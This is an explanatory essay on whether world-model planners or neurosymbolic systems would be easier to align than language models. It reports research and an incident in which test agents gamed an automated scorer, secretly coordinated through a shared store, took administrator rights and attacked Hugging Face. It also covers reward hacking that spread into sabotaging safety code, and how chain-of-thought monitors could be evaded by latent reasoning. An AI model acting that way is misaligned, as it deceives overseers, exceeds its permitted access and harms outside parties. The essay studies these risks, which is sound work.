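# Would AI alignment be easier or harder with world-model planners or neurosymbolic systems than with language models?

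## Three kinds of AI system and what aligning them means

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users want, including things nobody thought to write down. Most recent work on it concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train them first to predict human text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are language models, but some researchers expect or hope that another kind of system will overtake them. One candidate is the planner, which uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and then picks the actions whose results score best. Another is the neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, programs or logic.

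Whether such a change would make alignment easier or harder depends on how the systems work. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to monitor its drug stock and place orders, and has told it to prevent shortages at low cost. The pharmacists also want the system to be honest about what is in stock, to harm nobody while saving money, and to stop when told to, but the instruction leaves these out.

### Language models

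A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. To turn one into a language model, developers start with pretraining. The network reads a stretch of human text and gives a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. Training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and the process repeats over trillions of words. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) say that one reason this works so well for text is that the number of possible words is finite, so a network can output a probability for each of them. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known critic of language models, but he grants them this advantage.

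Pretraining produces a system that continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well add three more, since many documents are lists of questions. Instruction training fixes this by training the network, in the same way as before, on sample requests and good answers written by people. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher score, called reward. In the version that uses human feedback, people rate many of the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated well. Developers usually also train a second network to imitate the raters, because people are slow and expensive.

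For some tasks, a computer can determine the reward without human judgment, by running a program against tests or checking a mathematical proof line by line. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has made models much better at long problems. It has also lengthened the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, where it may try an approach, find a mistake and start over. Developers also connect the model to other software, so the model can issue a command, read the output and continue.

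In the stockroom, a language model gets its instruction in ordinary English, along with access to the inventory database and the ordering system. Every evening it reads the stock levels and the messages from the wards. It writes out some reasoning, for example that the heparin (a blood thinner) will run out on Thursday but the next regular delivery comes on Friday, and places an order. Nobody has defined "shortage" for it, so it relies on the meaning it learned from its training, as it does for "honest" and "harm".

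LeCun objects that a "pure" language model does not search for a good answer, and that no amount of instruction training covers the long tail of unusual questions. He acknowledges that some systems do a kind of search, in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a separate network chooses among them, but he says these are no longer pure language models. By that standard, hardly any leading system of 2026 is pure. So language models and planners both plan, but they do it differently. A language model plans partly in text that it writes and partly in numbers inside the network, while a planner has a separate procedure for planning, with separate parts.

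People also disagree about whether language models contain a model of the world at all. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, from September 2025, took the sceptical side, reporting that researchers find something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Its main evidence was a model from researchers at Harvard and MIT that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, the model's performance collapsed, which would not happen to someone with a consistent map. This is good evidence about that navigation model but rather weak evidence about the far larger general models of a year later. Whether or not a language model contains a coherent map, it has no component that an engineer can remove and use to predict the result of a proposed action, and this matters more for alignment.

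### Planners with a learned world model

People in this field call that component a world model. The idea is older than AI. Quanta Magazine traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s the program SHRDLU answered questions about a toy world of blocks using a model that its programmer had built by hand. Handmade models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea, because a network can learn its model from data. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

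A planner needs four things, and three lines are enough to write them down:

```
s₀   = Enc(x)
sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)
choose a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁  to minimise  C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)
```

The encoder, Enc, turns a raw observation x (camera images, database records) into a latent state s₀, a list of numbers that represents the situation. The predictor, Pred, is the world model proper. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Applying it repeatedly gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted states for a candidate plan. The cost function, C, assigns each predicted state a number, where lower is better. Finally, the search looks for the sequence of T actions with the lowest total cost.

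In a simplified version of the stockroom, 30 vials of an antibiotic are on the shelf tonight, and the wards use 20 a day. An order placed in the evening arrives the next morning. The cost function charges 1 euro for each vial left over at the end of a day, 60 euros for each delivery, and 100 euros for each vial that a patient needed and did not get. The planner compares the total cost of three plans over the next three days.

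| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order nothing | 10 left: 10 | 10 missing: 1,000 | 20 missing: 2,000 | 3,010 |
| Order 30 tonight | 40 left, one delivery: 100 | 20 left: 20 | none left: 0 | 120 |
| Order 30 tomorrow evening | 10 left: 10 | 20 left, one delivery: 80 | none left: 0 | 90 |

Waiting until tomorrow has the lowest total, so the planner chooses it. It carries out only the first step (no order tonight), then checks the stock again the next evening and makes a new plan. The chosen plan leaves ten vials to spare on the first day if the wards use 20 as predicted, but they would be five short if they needed 35. The 100 euros is somebody's guess at what a missing vial is worth, and if that guess is wrong, the planner will keep minimising the wrong total. The total also has no term for telling the pharmacist the truth.

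Real systems are more complicated in two ways. With hundreds of drugs and a month of days, a planner cannot try every plan. It may instead sample plans at random, keep the best few and sample again near those, or it may calculate how the total would change if each action changed slightly and adjust the plan to improve the total. The second complication matters more for alignment. A learned latent state might be a thousand unlabeled numbers, with no entry marked "vials on the shelf", and somebody still has to supply a C that gives sensible scores to lists like that.

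### MuZero, Dreamer and JEPA

Three well-known designs fill in this scheme differently. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. Its encoder turns the board or screen into a latent state, and its predictor returns the next latent state and the expected reward. Another network estimates how well things will go from there. Together, the rewards and this estimate serve as C, with the sign reversed. The search builds a tree of possible moves and explores the promising branches further. MuZero's training only requires the latent state to support good predictions of reward, outcome and choice of move, so the state does not have to resemble a board.

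Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, also learns an encoder and a predictor, but it is trained so that the latent state holds enough information to reconstruct the image it came from. Dreamer then trains another network, the actor, by reinforcement learning inside rollouts of the world model. A later version learned to find diamonds in Minecraft this way. After training, the actor picks each action without search, so Dreamer fits the formula only loosely, because the minimising happens during training. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system was trained in much the same way, in what Ha, talking to Goldman, called "hallucinated dreams".

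LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network can't usefully output a probability for every possible next frame of a video, because there are far too many, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable anyway. JEPA therefore trains an encoder and a predictor together and makes all its predictions in the latent state, from which the encoder can drop whatever it cannot predict. LeCun and Manyika compare this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. The training has to prevent a known problem called collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, making the predictions perfect but useless. LeCun also wants several such layers, with the higher ones dropping more detail to predict further ahead.

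A JEPA by itself is only an encoder and a predictor. It becomes a planner when somebody adds a cost function and a search. Meta did this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2 and a robot arm. The cost was the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of a photograph of the desired result.

In the stockroom, a planner like MuZero would search through possible orders every evening. One like Dreamer would train in advance on thousands of imagined months and then order without searching. One built on JEPA would need somebody to specify a well-run stockroom as a latent state. A photograph of full shelves would be a poor way to specify it, because full shelves are expensive and some of the drugs on them may be out of date.

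### Neurosymbolic systems

"Neurosymbolic" covers a lot of ground, but most of the systems take one of three forms.

In one form of neurosymbolic system, a neural network does the perceiving and a logic engine does the reasoning. DeepProbLog, a 2018 system from KU Leuven in Belgium, could learn to add handwritten digits this way. A network estimated which digit each image showed, as a set of probabilities, and a short logic program supplied the rule for addition. In the stockroom, a network would read labels and count boxes through a camera, then pass facts such as "30 vials of heparin, expiring in March" to the logic engine. The engine would apply rules that the pharmacists wrote, such as reordering any drug with less than a week's supply and no order on its way.

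In another form, a neural model proposes and a symbolic program checks or completes the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, solved olympiad geometry problems with a language model that suggested extra points and lines to draw and a deduction engine that worked out what followed from them. In a stockroom, a language model might draft each order while a small program checks that the order stays within budget and the legal limits on controlled drugs. If an order fails the check, the program returns it to the model with the reason.

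The remaining form has the planner's structure, but its world model is a program. In WorldCoder, also from 2024, a language model writes Python code to predict what each action will do, then corrects the code where its predictions don't match what happened. A planner then searches using the finished program as its Pred. For the stockroom, one line of the program could set tomorrow's stock to today's stock plus deliveries minus use, with a minimum of zero. SHRDLU's world model was also explicit, but people wrote it by hand. Having a machine write the model may or may not avoid the scaling problem that ended the handmade models.

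This last form is both a planner and a neurosymbolic system, and a language model writes its code. The three kinds are idealized categories, and many current systems combine them.

### What "easier" and "harder" mean here

Alignment is too broad a term for comparing architectures, so it helps to split it into three problems that an engineer could make progress on separately.

A specification states what the system should do, in the form the system uses. For a language model, that is the prompt and everything in its training that determines how it responds to the prompt. For a planner it is C, and for a logic engine it is the rules. Specification is easier when the staff can put more of what they want into that form. It usually fails through specification gaming, in which the system scores well on the stated goal in a way the people who set the goal did not want. For example, a stockroom system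 that counts unfilled requests as shortages could bring the count to zero by cancelling the requests.

Oversight means checking what a system is doing and stopping or correcting it when needed. The pharmacist has to be able to spot a bad order before the truck leaves. The stop button also has to work, even though the system's goal is to prevent shortages and it can't do that once it has been stopped.

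Interpretability means working out what a system's internal parts represent and how they produce its behaviour. Suppose the system doubles its order for one antibiotic overnight. It may have forecast an outbreak, its camera may have misread a label, or the larger order may have scored well because of a quirk in the cost function. The order form would look the same in all three cases, so we could only tell them apart by inspecting the system's internals or getting a reliable explanation from it.

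An architecture can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a planner's cost function can be a single readable line even if nobody can interpret the latent states it scores. A fair comparison also has to be between equally capable systems. A spreadsheet with a rule for reordering stock is very easy to align, mostly because it can do so little, but that doesn't help a hospital that needs a more capable system.

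### Where things stand in late 2026

Language models are ahead on ability, and they have started to do well at tasks that their critics thought needed another kind of system. In November 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of trials on RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed robots, according to *世界模型变天了*, a survey of that month's releases by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. The previous version had managed 27.6%. Anthropic says the new score beats most systems built specially for controlling robots. LeCun said in a lecture quoted by Goldman that systems built on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", but that description no longer fits these models, even though RoboDojo tests them only in simulation.

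Investors are nonetheless funding world-model companies. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its stated plan is closer to the formula above than that of any other world-model company. AMI Labs describes models that predict the results of actions in an abstract representation, and systems that use these models to plan "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include healthcare.

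It has not shown much yet. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the aim behind JEPA but also found current models brittle. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported that the field's leading companies, including AMI, were saying nothing about products, and that even some of their partners and suppliers did not know exactly what the companies were working on. Begeek interprets the silence as a way to guard against competitors, but the companies may also have no products to discuss.

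Other groups have shown more, though much of it is a different kind of system. World Labs, the company of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a model in September that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). Later that month the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for a reported 8.2 billion dollars (Deutscher, *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, 2026). Google DeepMind announced its latest simulator, Genie 4, on October 27 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It turns a text description or an image into a world that a user can move through and change. The *Genie 4* page says that continuous interaction is limited to around a minute and that objects and details can drift as the simulation runs. In one robotics experiment on the same page, a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan and Genie simulates the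 steps, so the language model does the planning.

Robotics provides the most measurable results. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released on November 9, is a "world action model", a single network that predicts both the coming video frames and the robot's movements. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's own account, reports an average success rate of 71% over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. It also reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" with no demonstrations, though 钛媒体 puts the average success rate in that condition at 40%. A system like this learns what to do largely from recordings of people and robots doing things, and nobody writes a separate cost function for it. The G0.7 model from the Chinese company 星海图 uses video prediction only in training and outputs actions directly when deployed.

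Baidu, Tesla and Waymo use world models differently, as simulators for testing or training driving systems, and these models don't control anything. So the term now covers at least three products: a planner's predictor, a robot controller that learned by forecasting video, and a simulator. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Li had published a taxonomy of world models to sort out the confusion. The differences between these products matter for alignment because only the planner has an explicit goal that somebody has to write, and planners are what the industry has shown least of in public.

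Cost may slow all of them down. Goldman reports that training on high-resolution video takes far more computing power than training on text, and that the startup Odyssey needs a whole NVIDIA H200 chip, priced at up to $40,000, for each person using its model. There is also no agreed way to judge the quality of a world model. Baidu proposed five criteria in November, but the only evidence that its own system meets them comes from Baidu. Later that month, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published an independent ranking of 16 world models. The best scored 53.32 and the open ones averaged 30.3, with weaknesses in physical laws and in cause and effect. If a planner's world model gets cause and effect wrong, the planner can choose a bad plan even after a thorough search.

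## What training on human text contributes to alignment

The language model in the hospital stockroom needed no definition of "shortage" because it had learned the word from human text. A model's natural-language prior is the set of human concepts, norms and habits of behaviour it takes from such text. In statistics, a prior is what is assumed before seeing the data. A planner that learned from video and sensor readings would start without most of this. How much that matters depends on which part of the prior we mean, and people who argue about it often mean different parts.

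### Concepts, instructions and habits

A language model learns concepts from human text. It can classify new cases as "expired", "honest" or "urgent" roughly as people would, so a pharmacist can use those words in an instruction and expect the model to apply them as intended.

Training on human text also teaches a model to interpret instructions with common sense. When the pharmacist asks for fewer shortages at low cost, the model tries to improve ordering and doesn't cancel the wards' requests just to lower the shortage count. A system could have the concept of a shortage and still take the instruction too literally.

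The remaining contribution is a tendency to act as people do. Pretraining makes a model likely to write what a person would have written next, and people writing to colleagues mostly tell the truth, do what they promised and stop when someone objects. The model picks up these habits without anyone giving it a reason to have them. Understanding alone doesn't produce them, since someone who hunts for loopholes in contracts usually knows exactly what the other side meant.

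A planner trained on video and sensor data would probably have concepts of boxes, shelves and falling, and perhaps of people in distress, but it could learn little about consent from that data. It also could not read instructions, because it would not take words as input. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, received its goal as a photograph. Engineers could add a language model to translate instructions into goals, but the planner could then follow the instructions only as well as the model translated them.

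A planner with a world model trained on video would also lack human habits, even though video is full of people behaving decently. A million hours of film from hospital pharmacies would let the world model predict that a pharmacist who runs short of a drug will phone the ward. But the planner chooses its actions by search, and that prediction doesn't make it inclined to phone the ward itself. Adding all the text on the internet to the world model's training data would give the planner concepts and better predictions of the staff's reactions, but still no tendency to behave like them. Robot controllers such as NVIDIA's GR00T 2 are an exception because they do copy recorded behaviour, though mostly hand movements.

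### Imitation and search

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that this missing tendency makes planners far more dangerous than today's language models. He develops the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and returns to it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The future system he worries about combines reinforcement learning with planning, and he thinks its safety problems would resemble MuZero's more than a chatbot's. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

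1. An AI that does something impressive, such as running a company for years, can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the good ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it is set up to pursue.
3. Pretraining produces imitation. When the text shows a person writing something in a certain context, training makes the model likelier to write the same thing in that context.
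4. A planner treats the same observation only as a fact about the world, which affects its actions only if it helps with the goal.
5. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them mostly isn't either. A search for outcomes uses any means that work, unless somebody designs it not to, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
6. So a very capable planner would, by default, lie to people and exploit them whenever that served its goal.

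Byrnes illustrates the step about facts with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Ordinary people also learn some of what they ought to do by watching others. Byrnes thinks this happens only because they have an inborn wish to fit in, and that they copy people they admire more readily than people they despise. A language model needs no such wish, because pretraining on a sentence in which Ahmed joins the queue directly raises the probability that the model will produce that sentence.

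The claim about ruthlessness concerns the default, and Byrnes thinks it probably has exceptions. He believes the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people care about others, which he attributes to innate social drives. He studies how those drives work so that engineers could build something similar. He does not object to ruthless planners that play chess or design chips. A stockroom planner whose world model covers only vials and deliveries is similar because it cannot represent deceiving a pharmacist, but the danger grows as the world model comes to include people.

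The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that only imitation and search can explain competence. When a commenter asked for the argument behind it, he answered that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable hunch, but it doesn't rule out mixtures. Another commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome.

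Cohen and Hutter defend the claim that imitation is safe more formally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training strongly penalises such imitations. One of the six objections they answer, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about. Whatever makes those decisions has a goal (accuracy), and nearly any goal becomes easier to reach with control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner decision-maker has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its effects covers only that computation, so it has no reason to try to control anything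 outside it.

This argument covers only systems trained purely to imitate, and it is fairly convincing about them. No leading language model of 2026 is trained this way, because developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. The conclusion is also only about extinction, and an accurate imitation of a person could still do all the ordinary harm that people do.

### How much pretraining supplies

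Byrnes puts about 99% of a language model's competence down to imitation and 1% to later training. To explain the figure, *Foom & Doom 2* follows a model's chance of solving a difficult mathematical proof through its training. We can express each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance:

```
bits added = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)
```

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
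|---|---|---|
| Random starting numbers | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After preference training | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies 95% of the bits, a little less than Byrnes's 99%. But Byrnes calls the example "somewhat-made-up" and offers it as a guess. He supports it by noting that later training changes the network much less than pretraining does, and that preference training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. He thinks later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already had.

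Even if the numbers were right, they would be weaker evidence about alignment than they seem. Much of the difference between a random network and a pretrained one is the ability to produce words and grammar at all, and a longer proof would make the random network's chance of producing it smaller and pretraining's share larger. A large change in conduct can take few bits. If pretraining leaves a model with a 99% chance of doing a task honestly and a 1% chance of cheating, raising the chance of cheating to 99% takes only 6.6 bits, fewer than the 8.2 that later training supplies in Byrnes's example.

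This conclusion would also change if later training supplied more of the competence. If pretraining had left the chance of a proof at 10⁻⁴⁰ and reinforcement learning had then raised it to 30%, reinforcement learning would account for 131 of the 164 bits. Training on that one problem couldn't do this, because a model that never finds a correct proof gets no reward, but training on easier problems first might. MuZero is the extreme case, since it learned its games with no human examples. Byrnes agrees that his rule of thumb may stop holding as the role of reinforcement learning grows, and says concern about scheming should then grow too.

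He has also described results that would or might confuse him. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and still got a model that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning had gone so far that the chain of thought was no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He would "maybe" be confused by a well-behaved model whose results the pretrained model would have had only something like a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing.

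### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes rejects the conclusion that developers should therefore stick to language models, because he thinks these models face a dilemma. If they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already written, and another kind of AI will eventually overtake them. If somebody does take them far beyond human data, it will be by giving them a full-strength search for outcomes, and they will lose the protection that came from imitating people.

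Later evidence has counted against the prediction that imitators will stall. In an early-2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Byrnes said he had stopped using the word "plateau" because language models clearly keep improving in some ways. He also conceded that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been made to guess beforehand. He still expected them to struggle with subjects that no human had written about. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the fact that, by the end of the year, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades.

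He could credit the result to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. That would preserve his claim about imitation, but it would mean language models have already begun to acquire the outcome-seeking he warns about. He could instead insist on the strict version of his test, which would seal millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years to see whether they develop new sciences built on other new sciences, as humanity did from 30,000 BC onwards. A proof of an old conjecture doesn't meet that standard. But nobody has run anything like this test, so it can't yet support either side.

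Several commenters disputed the other half of the dilemma, that more outcome-seeking must remove the protection. One put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" above 50%, arguing that developers can keep training a model's character while it learns, and that the model can check new lessons against its existing values. Byrnes answered that a system learning without human input needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He argued that this standard amounts to an objective, and that after enough learning the objective matters more than anything left over from pretraining. The commenter replied that developers choose the training mixture and can keep character training at a fixed share of it.

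I find the commenter's reply the stronger one for systems that people will build soon, and Byrnes's the stronger one for the sealed box.

The dilemma equates some outcome-seeking with total outcome-seeking, and every leading model of 2026 falls somewhere between the two. Planners also have no habits from imitation to lose. If Byrnes is right, language models lose their advantage over planners as they become more capable, but he gives no reason to think they would end up worse.

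### Bad examples and good ones

Human text also includes liars, bullies and villainous robots, and a model can pick up their habits. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest demonstration in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The examples never mentioned ethics or AI. Before this training, the model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions. Afterwards, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans.

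In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become hostile. So the hostile model had generalised from what the code implied about its author. This is hard to explain without the natural-language prior, because only a network that already links secret sabotage with malice could generalise from one to the other. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI supported this reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity, strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters, that helped control the effect. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's behaviour.

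Reinforcement learning can cause the same spread. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was then asked to work on safety-research code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the spread, even though it kept cheating. A planner with no prior from text couldn't fail in this particular way, because it would have learned no villainous character to adopt. A mistake in its cost function would still produce whatever behaviour the mistake favours, which may be terrible.

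If bad examples in text do harm, good ones might help. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

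The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written the artificial documents to match some of the scenarios and held out the rest to test whether the effect carried over to them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
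| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing examples of badly behaved AI. The advantage remained after instruction and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents lowered scores on standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points, and adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

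After the later training, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The scenarios are multiple-choice questions, so they measure what a model picks as an AI assistant's answer, and an agent working on a long task may act differently. Most importantly for Byrnes's argument, the later training did not include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which he expects to cause the damage.

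Still, this tool is easy to use, and the builders of a planner don't have it. Training the planner's world model on films about conscientious pharmacists would make it better at predicting what such pharmacists do, but would not make the planner itself conscientious.

### Reinforcement learning and the Hugging Face incident

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to gradually erode the prior. He argues that preference training removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't distinguish a model that is reliably nice from one that is nice only until it has an opportunity to benefit from behaving badly. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which favours the second kind of model. He describes this as an exchange rate, with developers gaining competence but losing some good conduct. Better training might reduce this loss, but he doesn't know whether it could eliminate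 it.

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

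The evaluation group METR sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents there worked together to cheat. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, and had given some of them impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They mainly worked to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, largely to find clues about how the scorer worked. Much of this was unnecessary, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers and OpenAI had not set up any such check.

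OpenAI's technical report traces much of this behaviour to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the location where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the interface did not allow, so it took over administrator rights on the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the runs behind the incident, and out-of-bounds probing over one of them. So reinforcement learning did teach these models to put the score ahead of the rules, much as Byrnes would predict.

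It did not remove the whole prior, though. METR found that the agents still recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and they knew what their instructions meant. Those that joined in did so despite this knowledge, which METR attributes partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and others pressured them to do it. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Human text has many examples of people going along with a group against their better judgment, so imitation may have contributed to the attack as well as restraining it.

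The models' behavior also still depended on their surroundings. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran the test with the software and system prompt from its products. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, and OpenAI's includes encouragement to stay within bounds. The experiment changed the software along with the prompt, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop. But a planner with a faulty cost function would not behave any better when asked to stay within bounds, unless its builders had found a way to turn that request into a cost.

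The incident doesn't show whether a model that has learned to cheat on tests also behaves worse when it isn't being scored. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. To answer such questions, The Decoder reports, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and search the training data. It also suggests removing parts of the data and training again to see what changes. OpenAI plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during reinforcement learning and to put more examples of safe conduct into pretraining.

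## Losing reasoning that people can read

METR's investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, said the team was "heavily reliant" on that text. In the same comment, quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, he said that agents reasoning in latent states would have greatly undermined the work. Planners such as MuZero always reason in latent states. Engineers can inspect other parts of a planner, such as the states it predicts and how it scores them, but it doesn't write out why it chose an action.

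### Why the text is worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard case for reading a model's reasoning. The paper has 41 authors, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action or have a person look at it. In the stockroom, an order form might look normal while the reasoning behind it mentions a plan to cancel the wards' requests.

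Models that cheated in tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so. Reasoning can contain incriminating statements that a final answer would leave out because of how developers train models. Training directly penalises final answers that look bad. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores only the result, so the reasoning affects the score only if it helps the model reach a good result.

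Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the important reasoning to show up in the text. Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing its steps down (necessity), and models tend to write their steps down even when they don't need to (propensity). Necessity is a much stronger reason, because a propensity can disappear after a change in training or when the model has been given a reason to hide its reasoning. They admit that nobody knows how much the success of monitoring so far has depended on propensity.

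### How many steps fit between two words

The necessity claim follows from how language models work. Nearly all the leading ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes new results from those of the layer below, for every word of the text at once. Information moves up the stack and from earlier words to later ones, but never down. A layer can do many calculations side by side, but a calculation that depends on the result of another must happen in a higher layer. So the number of layers, L, limits how many steps the network can do in sequence before it produces a word, however long the text in front of it.

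Writing gets around this limit because the network reads each word it has just produced. A result from the top of the stack re-enters at the bottom, and the next word gets another L steps:

```
longest chain with nothing written  = L
longest chain with n words written  = (n + 1) × L
```

Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, won't fit into a single pass, but the network could do it in ten passes by writing nine words along the way. In practice it would need many more words, because a word chosen from 100,000 passes on at most 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state is thousands of numbers.

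The argument shows that long sequential work must pass through the text, but not that people can understand the text. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining taught them to use words as people do, so the natural-language prior matters here too. They worry that enough reinforcement learning could undo this, since earlier experiments that rewarded only outcomes made models drift from legible English.

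Reading the text can also miss the incriminating part of the reasoning, which may be short enough to stay inside the network while the rest looks harmless. And some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. An agent with access to the hospital's ordering system could cancel every request for insulin with a single command.

### Systems that don't need to write

Engineers can also raise the limit by changing the network. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same text through its layers more than once before producing a word. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back into itself in place of a word, so it can continue for many steps without writing anything. Search in a planner is similar, because each step of a rollout builds on the last, as does each round of search.

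With some invented sizes, the difference looks like this:

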